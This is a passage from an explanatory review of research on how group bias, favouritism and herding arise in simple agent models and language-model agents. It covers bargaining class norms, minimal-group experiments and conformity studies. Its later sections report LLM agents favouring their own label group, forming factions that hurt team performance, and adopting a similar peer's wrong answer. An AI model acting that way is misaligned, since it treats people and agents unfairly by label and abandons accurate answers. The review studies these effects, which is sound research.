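The contrast between the rows is better evidence than the highest figure. An agent can discount outsiders but can never favour them, so mutations in an unprejudiced population can only add prejudice. If mutation chose the five levels evenly and selection had no effect, average prejudice would still drift to 0.5. Selection clearly has an effect in the first row, where agents depend on donations from outsiders and so need a good reputation among them.

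Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice needs little intelligence and could emerge among simple autonomous machines. Their model supports this for machines that can already discount outsiders, but it doesn't explain how machines would acquire that ability. Judgements about groups also don't have to become hostile. In the simulations of *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022), stereotypes often became too pessimistic about whether others would cooperate, but under more benign conditions they could become positive and cooperation between groups could flourish.

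### An unequal bargain that sustains itself

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), the agents have no inherited favouritism and no prejudice setting. Pairs of agents divide 100 units, and each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 100 or less, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

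| Own demand | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

An agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded, assumes that the next one will behave like them, and makes the demand with the highest average payoff. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead. When all agents look alike, the only stable norm is for everyone to demand 50. A population can also get stuck in a state where agents demand either 30 or 70 and often clash. In one run, this state lasted more than a billion periods.

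The researchers then made half the agents dark and half light. The colours meant nothing, and all agents followed the same rule, but each agent now kept separate memories of dark and light opponents.

Suppose a dark agent remembers ten light opponents, of whom eight demanded 30 and two demanded 50. Demanding 70 would have worked against the eight who demanded 30, so it earns 0.8 × 70 = 56 on average. Demanding 50 would have worked against all ten and earns 50. The agent therefore demands 70. If only seven had demanded 30, demanding 70 would earn 49 on average and the agent would demand 50 instead, so a single encounter can change its behaviour.

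The light agents then begin to remember dark opponents who demanded 70. A light agent that remembers five demands for 70 and five for 50 would expect to earn 25 on average by demanding 50, because half its opponents would leave it with nothing. Demanding 30 always earns 30, so it demands 30. Its next dark opponents then remember one more light agent that demanded 30, which gives them more reason to demand 70. Once all memories match this pattern, no agent can do better by changing its demand alone. A light agent that demands 50 gets nothing, and a dark agent that demands 50 earns 20 units less. The inequality lasts even though no agent prefers dark agents to light ones.

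In one run with 50 agents of each colour, this class norm appeared after 225 periods, or roughly 225 games per agent. Agents shared equally with their own colour, but in games between colours, dark agents got about 70 and light agents about 30. In another run, dark agents also dominated, while light agents failed to settle on a norm among themselves. Other starting states led to equal sharing between the groups.

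Axtell and colleagues proved that equal sharing is the most stable outcome in the long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random demands are rare. The payoffs suggest that this is because more random demands have to coincide to overturn equal sharing than to overturn the class norm. Under the class norm, a dark agent with ten memories stops demanding 70 once three of them are of light agents who asked for 50. Under equal sharing, an agent with the same number of memories needs about five of opponents demanding 70 before it lowers its demand.

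In practice, however, a fair norm can take an extremely long time to emerge. Even with ten agents of each colour and memories of ten opponents, escapes from a class norm were too rare for the researchers to study. Equal sharing would be a poor prediction for any society that lasts only a few thousand interactions.

### Why a minority can end up worse off

The two colours in the bargaining model are interchangeable, so over many runs with random starts, each should gain the advantage equally often. The inequality within a run is severe, but which colour it favours is due to symmetry breaking rather than collective bias.

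The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, in *Dynamics and Diversity in Epistemic Communities* (2019), used bargaining models of academic collaboration to argue that a minority can end up with less simply because it is small. Its members meet the majority more often than the majority meets them, so they learn sooner how to deal with the other group. In their models, the smaller the minority was, the more likely it was to lose out.

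If 10 light and 90 dark agents meet at random, about 91% of a light agent's games are against dark agents, while 10% of a dark agent's games are against light ones. Light agents therefore gather experience of the other group nine times as fast, and faster learning can be a disadvantage.

Suppose the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and agents with no experience of the other colour choose at random. Light agents, who are the minority, soon remember dark opponents who made the three demands equally often. Demanding 40 then earns 40 on average, demanding 50 earns 33, and demanding 60 earns 20, so light agents learn to demand 40. By the time dark agents, the majority, have much experience of light agents, most of those they have met demanded 40, so their best response is to demand 60.

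The disadvantage depends on the payoffs. If the possible demands are 30, 50 and 70, demanding 50 against the same random mixture earns 33 on average and demanding 30 earns 30, so the minority would move towards an equal split. Learning quickly can even help in games where agents first learn to demand more.

But when the minority repeatedly loses out, the result is collective bias, even though all agents follow the same rule and none prefers either colour. The symmetry argument doesn't rule this out, because the groups already differ in size.

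Whitaker and colleagues found another effect of group size. Prejudice became much more common when they split their agents 90 to 10 instead of equally, and agents copied partly from their own group and partly from everyone. A successful prejudiced strategy spread quickly through the small group, and the larger group then copied it. Prejudice therefore starts in the minority here, whereas the minority is its victim in O'Connor and Bruner's work, so the two studies found different effects.

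### Learning from a skewed environment

The rules in these models are fixed, but agents can also learn their behaviour by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts an agent so that actions followed by a reward become more likely. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to study statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by a visible trait because it correlates with something harder to see.

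Six players choose partners and row boats across a river to collect apples. A boat moves fastest if both partners row properly, and a bad partner can leave a player worse off for trying. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it throughout an episode. An agent can therefore choose partners by colour or by learning who rows well.

Each learning agent trained with partners from a community of 20 programs whose behaviour no longer changed. Half of the programs were purple and half were teal. Half rowed well, and the researchers varied how strongly colour correlated with good rowing. In the most skewed communities, all the good rowers were one colour. The researchers then tested the learner among unfamiliar partners whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

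The researchers compared how strongly each agent relied on colour and on behaviour when selecting partners. On their index, an agent choosing at random would score between −10 and 10, and one choosing purely by colour would score between 28 and 48. Agents from highly skewed communities always had positive scores, which rose roughly in line with the skew. Agents from balanced communities scored slightly below zero.

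Memory reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In tests with eight races, agents whose networks could carry information from one moment to the next scored 6.8 on average in the first race and 4.6 in the last. Agents without memory went from 8.7 to 13.2. Even the agents with memory never learned to ignore colour reliably, although they could see which partners rowed well.

The agents had no human training data, but their bias had the same kind of source as bias learned from lopsided text. The researchers built a correlation between colour and behaviour into the environment, and discrimination almost disappeared when they removed it. The other programs couldn't respond to the learner's choices, so the learner couldn't create or strengthen the correlation.

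In the bargaining model, the agents create the correlation themselves. Nobody tells light agents to ask for less, and at the start they don't. The two processes can also happen in sequence. An agent that joins a society with a class norm will find that light opponents ask for 30, and it will learn to demand 70 from them. A researcher who studied only the newcomer would correctly conclude that it had picked up a bias from a skewed environment, but earlier interactions produced the skew.

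### Newer models of learning and bargaining

More recent work is divided on how much designers have to build in for group bias to arise. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) studies reinforcement learners in two groups whose reputations depend on a fixed rule for judging behaviour. Some of these rules judge agents more strictly when they deal with their own group than with the other. Any unfairness that results from such a rule comes from the designers, as in the boat races.

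Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, built agents that learn from one another's opinions and also learn whom to trust. When an agent hears an opinion, let *a* be the probability it gives to that opinion being right, and *u* the probability it gives to the sender being unreliable. An unreliable sender is one that gives the opposite of the right answer. The probability of hearing that opinion is then

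*Z* = *a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)

and, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender is unreliable becomes *u*(1 − *a*)/*Z*. Agreement therefore builds trust, and disagreement reduces it. (The model uses an approximation to Bayes' rule that also keeps track of how uncertain the agent is.)

The researchers gave every agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents biased by adding an amount *b* to their sense of agreement with anyone who shared their label and subtracting it for anyone who didn't. If an agent has no view on the issue or the sender, *a* and *u* are both 0.5, and without bias it learns nothing about the sender from the message. With a *b* of 0.5, *a* becomes 0.69 for a sender with the same label and 0.31 for one with the other label. After one identical message from each, the agent thinks its fellow group member is 69% likely to be reliable and the outsider 31% likely.

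Populations of 100 agents without this bias split into two hostile camps, but camp membership was unrelated to the labels. When a positive bias was strong and common enough, trust split by label, and opinions sometimes did too. With *b* at 1 and half the agents biased, the two labelled groups distrusted each other, but their opinions did not consistently differ. Running the simulation 2,000 times as long barely changed this.

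This is consistent with the bargaining model, even though discrimination appeared only when the researchers added a bias towards labels. When *b* is zero, labels play no part in the calculation, so the agents could discriminate by label only by coincidence. The bargaining agents favour neither colour, but they can notice colour and sort their memories by it. That ability is enough for discrimination to arise when agents earn more by matching their demands to what the other group expects.

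Kamp and Fish (2024) mathematically proved a similar result for wages in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*. In their model, firms and job candidates are equally skilled and equally entitled to the value a hire creates. Each side is equally likely to make the first offer. If the other side rejects it, they can keep bargaining at a cost or leave and look for another match.

A theorem about bargaining between firms and job candidates shows that a wide range of wage splits can be stable. Suppose each further round of bargaining shrinks the value by 10% and firms are equally likely to meet two types of candidate. For any cost of leaving that the theorem covers, one type can receive 70% of the value and the other 30%. An even split for everyone is also stable. Each type accepts its share because of what it expects to happen if it holds out, and those expectations are correct as long as everyone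 else shares them.

A proof that an unequal outcome is stable doesn't show that agents would ever reach it. Kamp and Fish took a first step toward testing this by having a standard learning algorithm play a simpler version of the game with two players. The algorithm could settle on an unequal split, depending on its starting strategy and how it broke ties. Because this version has two players rather than two social groups, the bargaining model remains the better evidence that inequality between groups can develop from play.

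### What the designers put in

A sceptic can object that these models produce group bias because someone designed them to. The agents have no human training data, but designers who had read a great deal about people chose the labels, the payoffs and the rules for copying or remembering.

This objection is strong against some of the models. Whitaker and colleagues made prejudice a trait that could evolve, and Caticha and colleagues added the bias towards labels by hand. Hammond and Axelrod let agents inherit a separate rule for their own colour, although they gave equal treatment the same opportunity to spread. These models show how existing favouritism grows or affects a population, but they are weaker evidence of how it begins.

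The objection has less force against the bargaining model. Its designers supplied the colours and the ability to remember them, but no rule ranks one colour above the other or requires agents to treat them differently. The classes disappear when the colours are removed, so visible labels are necessary for this result. AI agents could easily have such labels, since those from different companies may have different names, roles or writing styles. Agents can sort their experiences by a label even if its designer didn't intend it to matter.

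These models can't be used to estimate how often AI agents will discriminate, because the bargaining agents consider only their own payoff and assume that future opponents will resemble past ones. A language model might have learned that equal splits are fair and demand 50 from everyone, and its training would then prevent the class norm from forming. It might also bring prejudices that make one group more likely to succeed from the start.

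Caticha and colleagues provide some evidence that language models update their views much as their simple agents do. In one experiment, they measured how far a model changed its opinion about a fictional question after hearing from an analyst with a known record. The change was in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In another, they measured changes in trust, and 86.0% of 712 went in the predicted direction. However, they had to fit the overall size of the changes in each experiment. They also tested only responses to individual messages, and they name testing whether a population of language models would divide along group lines as the next step.

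A direct test of the bargaining mechanism would also be fairly simple. Researchers could give a language model a record of ten opponents from another group, vary how many had demanded 30, and see when the model starts to demand 70. They could then swap the groups' names to check whether the model reacts to the record or to the names. If they measured the probability of each demand for every possible record, they could simulate large groups, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game, and find out whether unequal norms form and whether the same group keeps losing.

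## What makes language-model agents favour their own group

The agents in the bargaining model started with no bias about colours. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about "us" and "them" before they interact, so favouritism among them could come from both training and interaction. The label effect is the favouritism that a visible group name causes before any interaction. The history effect is whatever a record of past interaction adds to it.

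### Groups that share only a name

Social psychologists have a standard way to test whether a label alone makes people favour their own group. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by their taste in paintings but actually at random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys tended to give more to their own group, although its members had nothing in common but the label. Psychologists call these minimal groups, and later studies found the same favouritism across cultures and ages.

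The boys never awarded points to themselves, so they lost nothing by favouring their own group. This detail matters a lot for language models.

### What models learn about "us" and "them"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2025), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The models tended to favour the in-group and disparage the out-group, much as people do. Hu and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports the same bias in all four web text collections they checked, which developers commonly use for pretraining. In 44 models, warmth towards the in-group was statistically indistinguishable from the average in human text. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less hostile to the out-group, but not significantly less warm towards the in-group.

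The researchers also tested whether changing the training data would change the bias. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on partisan text, and its bias increased. When they removed every sentence that praised the in-group or attacked the out-group before fine-tuning, the bias was close to that of the original model, or below it.

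This is direct evidence that training data can make a model favour "us" over "them". Nobody has comparable evidence about the preference for M in the letter game. But a model that writes warmly about "us" might still divide points evenly, so these results provide a baseline for single models and don't show how agents treat each other.

### Small differences over 500 turns

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) gave each of 20 agents one of two invented group names, Kappa or Tilon. The agents interacted for 500 turns with randomly chosen partners. On each turn, one agent chose among six actions, including a compliment, an offer to cooperate and a criticism. Each action changed the trust between agents by a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents saw their current trust scores before choosing. Lee ran the experiment 20 times per condition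 with each of six fairly small models.

When agents could see the group names, all six models treated their own group better. By the end, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders by 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3), and the gap was still growing. They mostly gave insiders more compliments or offers to cooperate and gave outsiders more neutral responses. They didn't criticise or gossip more than before, so an auditor who only counted types of action would have missed the bias.

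The gap stayed below 0.008 when Lee hid the names, but the design almost guaranteed this. Lee had assigned the names according to the agents' numbers, so without the names an agent had almost no way to tell who belonged to which group. The comparison does confirm that nothing else in the simulation was producing the gap.

Lee's design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of history. The trust scores record earlier favouritism, so an agent that prefers an insider on turn 400 may be responding to the label, the score or both.

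### Separating the label from the history

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a much larger experiment to separate them. It covered fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to the flagship GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The experiment used about 4,400 small societies and 3.3 million model calls.

A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program wrote each division into the logs of the agents involved. By the end, an agent's log had about thirty entries showing who had given what to whom and which group everyone belonged to.

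Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points between two candidates, with no memory of its other answers. Chen varied one thing at a time, such as whether the agent saw its log or the candidates' group names. If *F* is the number of points for the in-group candidate minus the number for the out-group candidate, then

label effect = *F*(label, no history) − *F*(no label, no history)

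history effect = *F*(label, history) − *F*(label, no history)

Chen ran the core experiments in two versions. In the first, which closely resembled Tajfel's task, the agent gave away all ten points and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the second, the agent could also keep points for itself. The table shows some of the results, in points out of ten.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
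|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |

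Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when giving points away did not reduce their own. When it did, the effect shrank in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The prompt's wording contributed to the large effect in the first task. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero.

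According to Chen, every earlier one-shot study of minimal groups in language models used a task in which the agents had nothing to lose. Those studies probably overstate how much a group name alone would bias an agent that has something to lose. But the boys in Tajfel's experiments had nothing to lose either, so the fall from 6 to 2 doesn't show whether models differ from people.

The history effect, by contrast, was larger in the costly task. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models it was about 3.5 to 8 points, compared with typically about 1 point in the costless task. Chen attributes the small effect in the costless task to a ceiling, since an agent that already gives nearly everything to its own group because of the name has little room to give more.

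Agents also favoured newcomers from their own group, whom they had never dealt with and knew only by group name. For GPT-4.1 mini, history added 3.49 points of favouritism between strangers, nearly as much as between familiar agents. This effect grew with the number of rounds, although in GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two. It was also stronger in small societies and among members of a minority. When three agents faced nine, the effect was 5.8 points for the minority and 4.3 for the majority.

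Measuring favouritism in points probably exaggerates the history effect. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while nearly all the models kept fewer than 3 when given one. Suppose an agent keeps seven points and gives 2.5 to an insider and 0.5 to an outsider, a gap of 2. If it later gives away all ten, the gap grows to 6.7 even if the proportions stay the same. Part of the history effect may therefore come from agents giving away more points, most of which go to insiders as before.

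The size of the effect also depends on how Chen phrased the prompt. Across four wordings, it varied by more than two points in 8 of the 15 models. In GPT-4.1 mini, a plain-prose version of the prompt reduced the effect from 3.77 to −0.10. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for nine stronger models, in which history added more than two points under every wording.

Each figure comes from only four to eight societies. That is enough to detect an effect as large and steady as Terra's, whose 95% interval runs from 7.41 to 8.09, but not small differences between models. The paper's only author lists affiliations with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a company, Primitive Labs. The paper appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat the work.

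### Invented histories

To find out which part of the history mattered, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, except that the insider candidate had been stingy to the agent and the outsider candidate generous. The table gives the points for the insider minus those for the outsider in the costly task.

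| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Candidates were exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.73 | 0.93 | −5.61 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
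| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen points out that a model reciting the minimal-group findings wouldn't behave this way, which makes narrow data leakage an unlikely explanation. When candidates' records contradicted the group pattern, the eleven stronger OpenAI models relied on the individual's record, while the four smallest relied on the group pattern.

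Chen concludes that these agents have no fixed loyalty to their group, but conform to what they have seen its members do and use the group label to extend that behaviour to strangers. The reversals are strong evidence that observed behaviour can determine which group the agents favour. However, the test does not fully support the claim about loyalty, because Chen hid the group names during these decisions. The agents could still infer group membership from their logs, but showing the names adds about two points on most models.

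The scripts also don't fully separate conformity from repayment. Members of an agent's group treat it well when they favour their own group and badly when they favour the other. An agent that repaid those it knew and judged strangers by their label would therefore act much like one that conformed. Repayment can't be the whole explanation, though, because most models favoured their own group even when the log contained only their own past choices.

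Chen used the conformity account to predict how agents would react to new events. After members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds, its stated attachment to the group turned negative. In 14 of 15 models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored that attachment better than an apology or returned points, which is consistent with agents looking to the group for signs of what it approves. The account also predicted that a tournament winner who shared the prize would make agents more generous to the whole group, but agents only changed how they treated the winner.

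### Groups that never take sides

An agent has no history to follow in the first round, so if it favours a member of its own group then, it can't be conforming. If it does so regularly, it must have learned this response to group labels in training. On this reading, other agents then see the unequal split in their logs and follow it, which turns the learned favouritism into a norm.

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it has almost no label effect. In live societies, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and ten rounds of history did not change this. When Chen gave it an invented history in which each group favoured itself, Astra gave insiders 5.61 points more. A log of other agents' biased choices had a large effect (4.96 points), but a log of its own had little (0.23). Astra readily follows a biased norm but doesn't start one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaves in much the same way.

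GPT-4o mini also fits this reading. Its label effect is modest, and ten real rounds added only 0.73 points, for a total of about 2.3. The invented self-favouring history produced 5.73, so the model can clearly respond to a strongly biased history, but its own societies apparently don't produce one.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, copying its group's generosity to outsiders (−3.23) but hardly copying favouritism towards insiders (0.83). This suggests that training can limit which norms an agent adopts, as well as influence whether it starts one. The results also support a possibility from the bargaining model, that a language model inclined to split evenly would prevent an unequal norm from forming.

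If this reading is right, favouritism should spread from one agent to another. Researchers could test this by putting a few Terra agents into a society of Astra agents, with group names visible, and seeing whether the Astra agents begin to favour their own group. So far the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways, but it fits the view that interaction determines which tendencies from training show up in behaviour. On this reading, Astra agents already tend to follow others, and whether they favour their own group depends on what the others do.

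### Believing one's own side

Group membership can also affect which statements an agent believes. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B each play a character and answer questions. Two peers, one with a similar character and one with a dissimilar one, then argued for different wrong answers. The researchers considered only questions the model had first answered correctly, and measured bias as the chance of adopting the similar peer's error minus the chance of adopting the dissimilar peer's.

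All three models were more likely to adopt the similar peer's error, and the bias grew as the two peers became less alike. Removing the character descriptions brought the bias close to zero. When one peer was right, the models benefited more if that was the similar peer, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. Instructing agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias more than the two other remedies.

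The agents had no past dealings with their peers, so they must have responded to the descriptions. But these aren't minimal groups. Someone with a similar background may be a better guide on some questions. A model told to play a person may also imitate the favouritism it predicts that person would show.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, assigned groups by arbitrary colours. They put each of 12 models in "Group Blue" and showed it seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. When no groups were assigned, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were Green. The labels therefore reduced trust in outsiders more than they increased trust in insiders.

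When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the three rates were 6.7%, 8.0% and 4.8%, so most of the favouritism disappeared. Tests that require an immediate answer may overstate how much labels affect agents that have time to reason.

### When the other group is human

Some labels have meanings that training has made important. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and gave them a version of Tajfel's task. An agent chose one of 13 ways to allocate points to two recipients, and giving one more always meant giving the other less. The three sets of options differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

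Agents favoured their own group under all three sets of payments. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about how to treat humans, which the agents learned in training and which restrains a more general bias. They also found that the bias could persist when agents were unsure whether the other party was human.

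Soffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when the majority gave wrong answers. Their models were less influenced by a majority from the other colour group or from another company's model, but a human majority had nearly the same influence as an unlabelled one (11.8% against 13.3%). The researchers suggest that training rewards deference to people, or that models treat unlabelled participants as human by default.

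However, models can treat an out-group no worse than unlabelled strangers and still favour their own group. Soffer's models gave more weight to their own kind, following a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when it consisted of AI assistants. Caticha and colleagues suggest that models' known preference for their own text could act like a group bias and divide a mixed society into humans and machines. Wang and colleagues' first result counts against this where agents know who is human, but the allocator in their task had nothing to lose. Nobody has yet tested a human out-group in Chen's task, where the allocator does have something to lose.

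### Model names in mixed teams

Developers increasingly combine models from different companies, and a prompt or message header can easily reveal which model each agent runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) examines how revealing this affects teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from up to five model families, including Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the team had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, it had to vote members out until only a set number remained. The team won or lost together, so no agent gained by supporting its own family.

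In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The researchers recorded how often a recipient's next vote matched the one it had received. They then searched for clusters of agents that tended to agree and compared these with the model families, using a score that is about 0 when clusters and families are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly.

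| Names shown to agents | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When the names were false, the agents clustered by the name they saw and mostly ignored the real family. All 24 experiments with true or false names, each consisting of 50 runs, met the researchers' test for factions. None of the 12 experiments without names did, also with 50 runs each. The researchers also found factions when they replaced the family names with colours and when teams elected a leader to answer difficult science questions.

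The factions hurt the teams' performance. Across the two voting games, teams that saw true model names needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them available to the program that manages the agents.

This is strong evidence that agents can use a visible label to coordinate as a team, but weaker evidence that they like their own kind. A team choosing among interchangeable candidates needs some way to agree, and family name is an obvious one. In the elimination game, the required number of survivors equalled the size of the smallest family, so "keep one family" was a possible plan. Agents might have tried to coordinate using the labels and failed because different families proposed different plans.

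The researchers also scored each run as a whole, so the scores combine the agents' first response to a name with everything they did afterwards. Comparing clusters from the opening rounds with those from later rounds would show whether interaction made the factions stronger.

### Factions without labels

None of these experiments found factions among language-model agents that had no labels or other visible differences, but the researchers checked only for factions that matched groups they already knew about. Del Giudice and colleagues compared clusters in their unlabelled teams only with the true model families. A score near zero shows that Gemma agents didn't side with each other, but the team could still have split in some other way. Lee measured trust only between the hidden groups, so a faction with members from both would have gone unnoticed.

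Models from different families write differently, and Del Giudice and colleagues found that each model gave slightly higher probabilities to messages from its own family. In these games, however, this familiarity wasn't enough to split the unlabelled teams into factions by family within 20 or 30 rounds.

Factions can in principle form without labels. They did so in simulations by Caticha and colleagues, where chance differences at the start decided which camp each simple learning agent joined. The researchers have not yet repeated the test with language models.

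Finding such factions would require a different analysis. Researchers could divide a team into clusters using only the first half of a run, then check whether the same agents still trusted and supported each other in the second half. Real factions would persist, unlike most chance clusters. Logs from existing unlabelled experiments might be enough for a first attempt. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies language-model agents in an open-ended world, tags events in which agents explicitly form or break alliances. Researchers could also use these tags to look for alliances that match no label the designers supplied.

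## Whether agents herd and polarise because of one another

Agents can influence each other even without group names. An agent that can see what others have chosen may copy them, and if enough agents do this, the whole group settles on one answer, which is called herding. A group can also polarise, splitting into camps whose opinions move apart. Either result could come from the agents' influence on each other, from leanings they all acquired in training, or from the roles and connections that researchers assigned.

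### When copying is sensible

Two economics papers from 1992 showed how sensible people can herd on a wrong choice. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described people who choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

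Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option, and each agent receives a private signal that is right two times in three. The first agent follows its signal, so its choice reveals what the signal was. The second does the same, assuming it goes with its own signal when that conflicts with the first choice and the evidence is even. If both choose A, the third agent can infer two signals for A. Each doubles the odds, making them 4 to 1 in favour of A. If its own signal points to B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and A is still right with probability two thirds. The third agent should therefore choose A whatever its own signal is.

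This is an information cascade. The third agent would have chosen A whatever its own evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. It faces the same odds as the third and also chooses A. Later agents are in the same position, so a hundred agents can all choose A based on the evidence of only the first two.

The first two signals are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. If they conflict, the process in effect starts again, so one cascade in five is wrong. A lone agent would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps. But a majority vote among 101 agents who all followed their own signals would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

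Agents in a cascade copy earlier choices because those choices contain evidence, but agents can also conform without any evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes two kinds of conformity in people. In informational conformity, people assume that others are more likely to be right, and in normative conformity, they go along with the group to avoid social costs and gain acceptance. It's hard to say what normative conformity would mean for a language model, and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart there. When researchers say that a model conforms, they are describing its behaviour, and they usually don't know the reasons for it. They can come closest to ruling out a cascade by offering a choice about which no agent could have any evidence.

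### Following a majority with nothing to go on

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, set up such a choice. Each agent supported one of two meaningless letters, and every group started evenly divided. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and the letter each supported, and asked which letter it wanted to support. Unlike players in the naming game, the agents earned nothing by matching. They had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The program also swapped the letters between the two sides at random, so a model's preference for one letter couldn't help either side.

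Let *m* be the first side's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other side's share. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first side was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support one side, so that *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 0, the next agent chooses that side half the time. With a *β* of 1, it does so 60% of the time, the same as if it copied someone at random. The figure is 69% for a *β* of 2 and 82% for 3.75, the value that reproduces how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed. A small lead tends to grow if *β* is above 1 and to disappear if it is below 1.

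In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 simulations. Groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents went slightly against small majorities. Llama 3 70B groups moved strongly towards agreement but didn't reach it within ten updates per agent.

The researchers supplied the letters and the list, and the model supplied the tendency to follow the majority. Interaction among the agents produced the agreement and determined which side won. Because the program kept swapping the letters, the winner was random, so the result is symmetry breaking and is not evidence for or against collective bias.

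Calling the other agents "friends" in the prompt seems to have made little difference to the most advanced models. They behaved almost identically under all five wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried, including some that mentioned only "people". But the list was the only thing in the prompt on which a model could base an answer. Nobody told the models that the letters were meaningless, so a model may have taken thirty supporters as weak evidence that a letter was somehow better.

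### The size at which groups stop agreeing

For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Larger groups also need a stronger force to become unanimous. If everyone supports one side, the next agent breaks away with probability

1/(1 + e^(2*β*))

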